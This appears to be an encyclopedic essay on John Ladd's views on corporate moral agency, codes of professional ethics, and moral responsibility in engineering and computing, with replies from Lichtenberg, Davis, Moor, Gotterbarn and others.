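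Axeman complained that moral projection bypasses managers, the people who could use moral advice. Goodpaster's approach seems more useful as guidance for managers than as proof that companies have consciences. In the University of St. Thomas's *Conscience and Corporate Culture*, he later described a pattern behind corporate disasters in which an organization's culture is fixated on certain goals, whatever the consequences, and its members rationalize what they do to achieve them. Ladd described something similar, but he thought it was built into the idea of a formal organization, while Goodpaster regarded it as a failing that leaders can correct.

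### Individual responsibility and the current debate

Ladd returned to the subject in "Corporate Mythology and Individual Responsibility" (1984) and "Persons and Responsibility: Ethical Concepts and Impertinent Analogies" (1986). He still rejected the comparison between corporations and persons, and put more emphasis on the individuals who work in corporations. One danger of calling the heater company a moral person is that everyone who handled the valve decision can then blame the company.

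The 1970 argument seems to allow the same excuse, since it attributes decisions to the organization. Ladd needs to distinguish between who officially makes a decision and who is morally responsible for it. The order to keep the old valve may officially be the company's, but the manager still wrote it, knew what it would do and could have refused. Cases are harder when no single person knew enough to see the danger.

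Recent work on group agency suggests that some decisions are difficult to trace to individuals. In *Group Agency* (2011), Christian List and Philip Pettit drew attention to a problem with majority voting. As a second hypothetical example, suppose three members of a safety committee agree to recall a heater only if it is dangerous and a recall would reduce the danger.

| Member | Is it dangerous? | Would a recall help? | Recall it? |
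|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| B | Yes | No | No |
| C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

If the committee votes on the two questions and follows the results, it has to recall the heater, although two of its three members think it shouldn't. This supports Ladd's claim that an organization's decision can differ from the judgments of its members. But it also raises a problem for him, because one of the questions could be moral, such as whether it would be wrong to expose customers to the risk. A procedure can take moral judgments as inputs even if the organization has no feelings about them.

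Philosophers still disagree about whether that is enough. In *The Fallacy of Corporate Moral Agency* (2015), David Rönnegard cites Ladd's paper and argues that corporations lack the capacities for intention and autonomous choice that moral agency requires. Amy Sepinwall, who also cites the paper, reviews the debate in "Corporate Moral Responsibility" (2016) and concludes that the answer depends on why one is asking. In a University of Reading thesis, Hull similarly treats corporate moral responsibility as a choice a society can make.

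The working paper *A practical reasoning perspective on corporate integrity* comes especially close to Ladd's original problem. It describes a vocabulary of efficiency and a vocabulary of deep values that do not translate into each other. Managers "patch heroic mission statements into profit targets", and scholars do much the same with the interests of other people a business affects. The paper proposes holding any agent that makes choices, individual or corporate, to the requirements of practical reason. Ladd would probably have agreed with the diagnosis, but he would have denied that an organization can be the kind of agent this solution requires.

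The dispute affects how to control companies. *Corporate social responsibility and the supposed moral agency of corporations* treats corporate moral agency as a mistake and proposes moving from business ethics to "business politics". That fits Ladd's view fairly well, since people who can't appeal to a company's conscience can still change the laws and penalties it faces. Caulfield and Laufer (2019), who are more critical of everyone involved, argue that much scholarship on corporate moral agency serves ideological ends, and that the endless search in criminal law for a theory of corporate personhood has left the authorities reluctant to use formal controls against serious corporate wrongdoing.

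## Responsibility in the professions and with computers

In his later work Ladd often wrote about people whose jobs give them power over others, such as doctors, engineers and programmers. An official who serves an organization's goals can excuse himself by saying that the decision wasn't really his. Ladd thought professionals could excuse themselves in a similar way by pointing to a written code of ethics, and anyone who works with a computer could do so by blaming the computer.

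### The case against codes of ethics

Ladd published "The Quest for a Code of Professional Ethics: An Intellectual and Moral Confusion" in 1980, in an American Association for the Advancement of Science volume on the ethics activities of scientific and engineering societies. Many such societies had a code of professional ethics, a set of written rules that a society adopts for its members and calls ethical. Ladd thought the whole idea was absurd and that the codes were likely to do more harm than good.

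Ladd argued that ethics consists of questions that people have to examine and debate, and that no authority can settle them. An association can set its membership fee by a vote, but it can't make a practice right or wrong that way. He said that codifying ethics made no more sense than codifying medicine or architecture.

The history of engineering codes gives Ladd some support. The 1912 code of the American Institute of Electrical Engineers, reprinted in Luegenbiehl and Davis's *Engineering Codes of Ethics*, made protecting a client's or employer's interests the engineer's first professional obligation. Later American codes put public safety first. Engineers who thought the 1912 rule was wrong must have judged it by some standard other than the code itself.

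Ladd's comparison with medicine is less convincing. Medical bodies publish treatment guidelines and revise them as the evidence changes, and nobody thinks a treatment works because a guideline recommends it. A code of ethics could record a profession's best current thinking in the same way.

Ladd also drew on Kant. Even if everyone in a profession agreed on the correct principles, he argued, imposing them would make ethics heteronomous, when ethics presupposes that people direct themselves. An association that attaches penalties to its principles turns them into something like laws or club rules. Ladd accepted that associations may have such rules but objected to calling them ethics. He thought ethics could be used to judge a code but could never be identical with one.

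A professional association claims that its code settles what its members ought to do, often without giving reasons. Ladd's account of the Navajo moral code in his first book only described what people accepted.

Ladd's other main claim was that professionals have no special ethics. In his view, doctors have no special right to deceive patients, and lawyers have no special right to bully witnesses. He accepted that working for individual clients creates relationships that call for particular trust and loyalty, but he didn't think professional training made anyone an expert in ethics.

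According to Whitbeck (2004), in *Investigating Professional Responsibility*, philosophers in the 1970s often made similar claims, pointing out that the rules about honesty are the same for a physician, a lawyer and a bricklayer. Whitbeck thinks this is trivially true but leaves out what people in each profession have to watch for. Engineers, for example, are responsible for the safety of people they will never meet, so a doctor's experience with patients is a poor guide for them. She thinks codes can help by recording common temptations and mistakes. Ladd could accept this and still say that the underlying principles are common to everyone, but Whitbeck's point makes his claim less useful to an engineer making a decision.

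### What a code might do

Ladd considered several objectives a code of ethics might have. It might inspire members to behave better or alert them to moral aspects of their work. He had no objection to these aims but doubted that a code would achieve them, since good people already know they shouldn't cheat and bad ones will ignore the code. It might be used to discipline members, although he noted that associations had often used their codes against people who criticized colleagues or took their clients. It might also guide members in hard cases, but Ladd thought a code was much too crude to help with a real moral dilemma and unnecessary in an easy case.

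Ladd was more favorable to codes that tell clients and employers what to expect. An engineer whose boss wants him to hide a dangerous defect can point to the code and say that no engineer may do so. This benefit is substantial, and it is hard to reconcile with Ladd's claim that codes contribute nothing to ethics.

Ladd thought codes also did harm. They could make professionals complacent, because someone who has met the code's minimum requirements may feel no need to do more. They could help cover up irresponsible conduct by giving it an official appearance of respectability. They could also discourage dissent within a profession.

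Ladd especially worried that codes of ethics draw attention from macro-ethics to micro-ethics. Micro-ethics, in his terms, covers moral questions between individual professionals and the people they deal with, such as whether a doctor should tell a patient the truth. Macro-ethics covers a profession's collective power in society. As groups, for example, doctors affect the cost of health care, and engineers affect which technologies a country builds and who lives near the resulting waste. A code that tells each doctor to be honest can leave the medical profession's political influence unexamined.

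This criticism applies to many codes, but an association could write rules about its own lobbying or about access to its services. Ladd would probably have replied that a profession is unlikely to write rules that seriously limit its own power.

### Lichtenberg and Davis on codes

In *What Are Codes of Ethics For?* (1996), the American philosopher Judith Lichtenberg replied that Ladd's argument depends on an exaggerated emphasis on the word "ethics". If only autonomous conduct can be ethical, a code of ethics is impossible by definition, but an association can call it a code of conduct instead. People often care more about what others do than why they do it. Laws against murder also restrict autonomy, and nobody considers that a good reason to repeal them.

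Lichtenberg also denied that following a code means obeying it blindly. A professional who thinks about a rule may come to agree with it. If she disagrees, she can break it, and if the rule is important she should do so openly and explain why. A code, like a law, creates a presumption that people should comply, which a strong enough reason can override.

She answered the claim that good people don't need codes and bad people ignore them by pointing out that most people are somewhere in between. Some haven't thought about what they are doing. A professor who makes passes at his students may never have seen this as an abuse of his position, and a clear rule makes that harder to overlook. The wording matters too, because the American Medical Association used to condemn "sexual misconduct" without defining it, and a doctor could assume that the term didn't cover him. A later version of the rule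 said that any sexual contact during the doctor-patient relationship counts.

Codes can also make good conduct easier. If one firm gives up a misleading kind of advertising, it may lose customers to its rivals, but if they all give it up, none of them has a disadvantage.

Lichtenberg's reply succeeds against Ladd's claim that codes have few benefits. It is weaker against his point about authority, since Ladd already accepted that associations could have codes of conduct. He objected to an association claiming the authority to say what is ethical, and Lichtenberg's proposal to drop the word "ethical" gives him much of what he wanted.

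Michael Davis, an American philosopher who has written extensively on engineering, made a stronger case for the word "ethics". *Thinking Like an Engineer* (Davis 2009), a reposted version of an essay from the early 1990s, argues that a code is central to advising engineers, judging their conduct and understanding engineering as a profession. His main example was the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Engineers at the company that made its booster rockets had warned against launching in the cold. The company's vice president for engineering at first agreed with them but changed his mind after his boss told him to think like a manager.

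Davis regarded a code as an agreement among engineers about how to practice. An engineer who is alone in refusing to approve an unsafe launch may lose his job to someone more willing. If engineers generally refuse, his employer will have trouble replacing him, so he can refuse at less risk. Each engineer benefits from the others' restraint, so Davis thought it unfair to enjoy that protection without following the code.

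Davis writes in *ethics and engineering* that the profession doesn't excuse engineers who say they never agreed to anything, because people commit themselves to the code when they claim to be engineers.

This partly answers Ladd, who said that agreement can't establish ethical principles. Davis doesn't need it to, because ordinary morality already requires people to do their fair share in an arrangement that benefits them. The agreement only determines what that share is. Similarly, a promise to feed a neighbor's cat creates a duty to feed it without creating the principle that people should keep their promises.

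Davis's argument depends on the code being fair and on engineers actually following it. An engineer who has never read the code and works where everyone ignores it gets little protection from it and probably owes little in return. Davis's position is also somewhat circular, because his definition of a profession already makes codes central. Byrne (2000), reviewing Davis's *Thinking Like an Engineer*, notes that Davis defines a profession as an organized group that limits its activities by a code of ethics.

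### Engineers, doctors and Bhopal

Ladd turned from codes to responsibility in *Collective and Individual Moral Responsibility in Engineering* (1982), a paper for a magazine published by the main professional body for electrical engineers. He examined how the responsibility of engineers as a group relates to that of each engineer. Fielder had pointed out in *Collective Responsibility in Engineering* (1981) that most engineers work for organizations, which greatly limits their ability to exercise responsibility together. He thought this raised serious doubts about whether engineering was a profession.

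An unsafe bridge illustrates the difficulty. Engineers as a group may know more than anyone else about the danger, but the one engineer who has seen the drawings works for the builder and has no authority to stop construction. Saying that the profession is responsible gives that engineer no guidance, while holding only the engineer responsible leaves out everyone who could have made it safer to speak up.

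Ladd wrote about medicine in similar terms in "Legalism and Medical Ethics" (1979), where he criticized the habit of treating the relationship between doctor and patient mainly as a matter of rules and rights, which leaves out much of the concern a sick person needs from a doctor. The same year he edited *Ethical Issues Relating to Life and Death*, a collection that includes his own essay on the definition of death and the right to die.

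"Bhopal: An Essay on Moral Responsibility and Civic Virtue" (1991) dealt with the December 1984 leak of toxic gas from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, which killed thousands of people. A subsidiary of the American company Union Carbide ran the plant, and Union Carbide blamed sabotage by a worker. Even if that were true, it wouldn't explain why several safety systems were out of use at the time or why so many people lived next to the plant.

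Ladd treated responsibility as a civic virtue, a concern for the safety of others that members of a community ought to have. This idea can be used to ask what managers, engineers and officials should have done before the Bhopal gas leak, even if one person set it off. It is much less help in deciding who should pay the victims, who needed money and medical care. Someone had to establish liability for that.

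### Computers and the search for someone to blame

Ladd gave his fullest account of responsibility in "Computers and Moral Responsibility" (1989). In the chapter's opening, which PhilArchive reproduces, he argues that computers raise new sorts of moral problems, and that philosophers will have to restructure their traditional categories considerably rather than simply apply them to new situations.

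Ladd wrote that computers had created "new vices and new virtues", along with new institutions and new ways of helping and abusing people. He therefore rejected the idea that technology is morally neutral. People who have stopped noticing a computer system may also forget that somebody chose to use it, according to an older Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, *Computing and Moral Responsibility*, which quotes Ladd's chapter at length.

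Ladd was troubled by cases like this hypothetical one. A hospital uses a program to calculate drug doses at 5 milligrams per kilogram of body weight. The programmer assumes that staff will enter weights in kilograms but doesn't label the box, and the hospital's forms give weights in pounds. A nurse copies "132" from the form of a patient who weighs 132 pounds (60 kilograms), and the program recommends 660 milligrams instead of the correct 300. The nurse gives that dose, and the patient dies.

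Ladd thought it was "anthropomorphic nonsense" to hold any system, technological or social, morally responsible, which matches his denial that organizations are moral persons. If people at the hospital call the death a computer error, they are blaming a program that did the calculation correctly and could not understand what a patient was. Blaming the program also gives everyone a reason to stop looking for the people who could have prevented the death. Ladd thought that when computers take over people's work, they create the illusion that people have handed over their responsibility too.

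Some philosophers have been more willing to consider computers responsible. Daniel Dennett argued in 1997 that a machine could be responsible if it had knowledge of the world and beliefs about its own beliefs. However, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012, revised 2023), which replaced the older entry, reports that most philosophers agree present computers aren't moral agents in a sense that would make them responsible. Even Dennett's view wouldn't help the programmer in the hospital case, because a dosage calculator has no beliefs.

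Blaming a single person isn't much better. Investigators might blame the nurse and close the case because she was the last to act. But the programmer could also have saved the patient by labeling the box, the managers by testing the program with their own forms, or a pharmacist by questioning the dose.

Ladd called the usual approach negative responsibility, meaning liability to blame or punishment. People who think this way look for whatever would excuse them, and finding one guilty person seems to excuse all the others. Positive responsibility is concern for what happens to other people. It applies before anything goes wrong, and no one is relieved of it because someone else has it too. Ladd added that it is often indirect, so a programmer has it even toward patients he never meets.

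Ladd held that several people can each be fully responsible for the same thing. He saw moral responsibility as more like the duty of two lifeguards who can both reach a drowning swimmer than like legal damages. Each lifeguard has a full duty to save her, whereas a court can divide $900,000 in damages among three defendants, and each dollar that one of them pays is a dollar less for the others.

Ladd thought computers were better suited to tasks that require fast and accurate processing over long periods, and people to situations where surprises call for judgment. He didn't conclude that people should keep computers out of important work, but where a computer error could be disastrous, he wanted people to be able to step in and take back control. That safeguard only works if they understand the situation well enough to notice the error, and the nurse, who could have overridden the program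 at any time, didn't know there was a reason to.

### Moor and the need for new categories

The American philosopher James Moor had given a different account of what was new about computers. In *What Is Computer Ethics?*, Moor (1985) wrote that a typical problem arises from a "policy vacuum", in which computers let people do something but there is no adequate policy on whether they should. He thought this would keep happening because computers are "logically malleable", meaning that people can adapt them to any activity they can describe in terms of inputs, outputs and logical operations.

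Filling the vacuum often requires conceptual work first. To decide who may copy a program, for instance, people must decide whether it is more like a text, which copyright can protect, or a process, which a patent can protect, or an idea that nobody can own. Moor also emphasized that computer operations are usually invisible. In one of his examples, a bank programmer had the computer send the fractions of a cent left over from interest calculations to his own account.

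Ladd and Moor agreed that one can't get the answer simply by applying an old theory to a computer. But Moor thought new concepts were needed mostly for things like programs and money, and he still relied on ethical theory for the basic categories, such as rights and impartiality. Ladd thought one of those basic categories, responsibility, needed revision.

It isn't clear that computers were the reason looking for a single culprit failed. The hospital could have made the same mistake with a printed dosage table, and Ladd applied much the same idea to a chemical plant. Computers make the problem more common because many people work on one system and few of them see its effects, but the approach was already flawed. The wider dispute continued after 1989. In *Sorting Out the Uniqueness of Computer-Ethical Issues*, Johnson asks whether computing requires a "new ethics" or only presents old issues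 in a new guise. Ladd's chapter supports the second view more than he intended.

### Gotterbarn and the limits of positive responsibility

The software engineer and ethicist Donald Gotterbarn applied Ladd's distinction to programmers. Gotterbarn (2001) describes a programmer whose software moved an X-ray device accurately up and down a pole. A technician told a patient to get off the table and then lowered the device to table height, but the patient hadn't heard and the device crushed him to death. The programmer had done exactly what the job specified. Gotterbarn thought that if the programmer had considered how people would use the machine, he might have made the software require confirmation before lowering the device that far.

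Ladd called the attitude behind such mistakes "task responsibility", which limits a person's responsibility to one narrowly defined job. Gotterbarn wanted programmers to replace it with positive responsibility and argued that they could do so whichever moral theory they accepted. He also modified the idea, writing that several people can be responsible to varying degrees. A consultant who knew his client's information was incomplete therefore bears more responsibility than the designer who worked for him. This is more practical than treating everyone as equally responsible, but it brings back some of the weighing of fault that Ladd wanted to get away from.

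Gotterbarn applied the idea to the Therac-25, a radiation machine that massively overdosed six patients in the 1980s and contributed to the deaths of three. Nancy Leveson and Clark Turner investigated the accidents and found many causes, including software errors and poor testing. They concluded that it was hard to blame any one person. Gotterbarn replied that the developers were still responsible, even if nobody could find a single place to put the blame.

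One objection is that people who share a responsibility may each leave it to the others. If five people all have a duty to check a dose, each may assume that another has done it. Ladd saw part of this problem. He warned that talk of collective responsibility can hinder improvement if nobody investigates what went wrong, and he wanted investigators to presume that somebody was responsible "no matter how difficult it may be to determine". The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum recommended a similar presumption in 1994 but allowed that a careful inquiry might find nobody at fault. Her version seems better, since complicated systems can fail even when everyone has taken reasonable care.

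Stieb (2008), in *A critique of positive responsibility in computing*, went further and attacked positive responsibility as a vague and impossible ideal. He argued that it required programmers to satisfy "social needs" that nobody has the authority to define, and confused efficient engineering with moral engineering. Gotterbarn denied holding so extreme a view. Still, concern for others has no obvious limit, and Ladd's definition doesn't set one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy asks, for example, whether phone manufacturers should have foreseen that people would use their products in roadside bombs.

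Ladd's supporters could limit the duty to harms that a person can reasonably foresee and do something about. That would cover the unlabeled box in the hospital program but probably not the bombs. People can still fail within those limits. The encyclopedia describes more recent work by Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci on an "active responsibility gap", which occurs when the people who design or use a system aren't aware, capable or motivated enough to meet their obligations. Their idea of active responsibility is close to Ladd's positive responsibility, and they propose changing organizations and technology as well as people's attitudes.

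Nissenbaum wanted everyone involved in a failure to answer for their part in it, but she also wanted the makers of defective consumer software to be liable for the harm without anyone having to prove fault. Such a rule would give a company a reason to label the box even if nobody there cared about patients.

The hospital could also make one pharmacist responsible for checking every dose, so that no one could assume somebody else had done it. Ladd's worry about task responsibility would then apply to the nurse, who might stop thinking about doses because they were now the pharmacist's job. She would still have to speak up if she noticed that 660 milligrams looked far too high.
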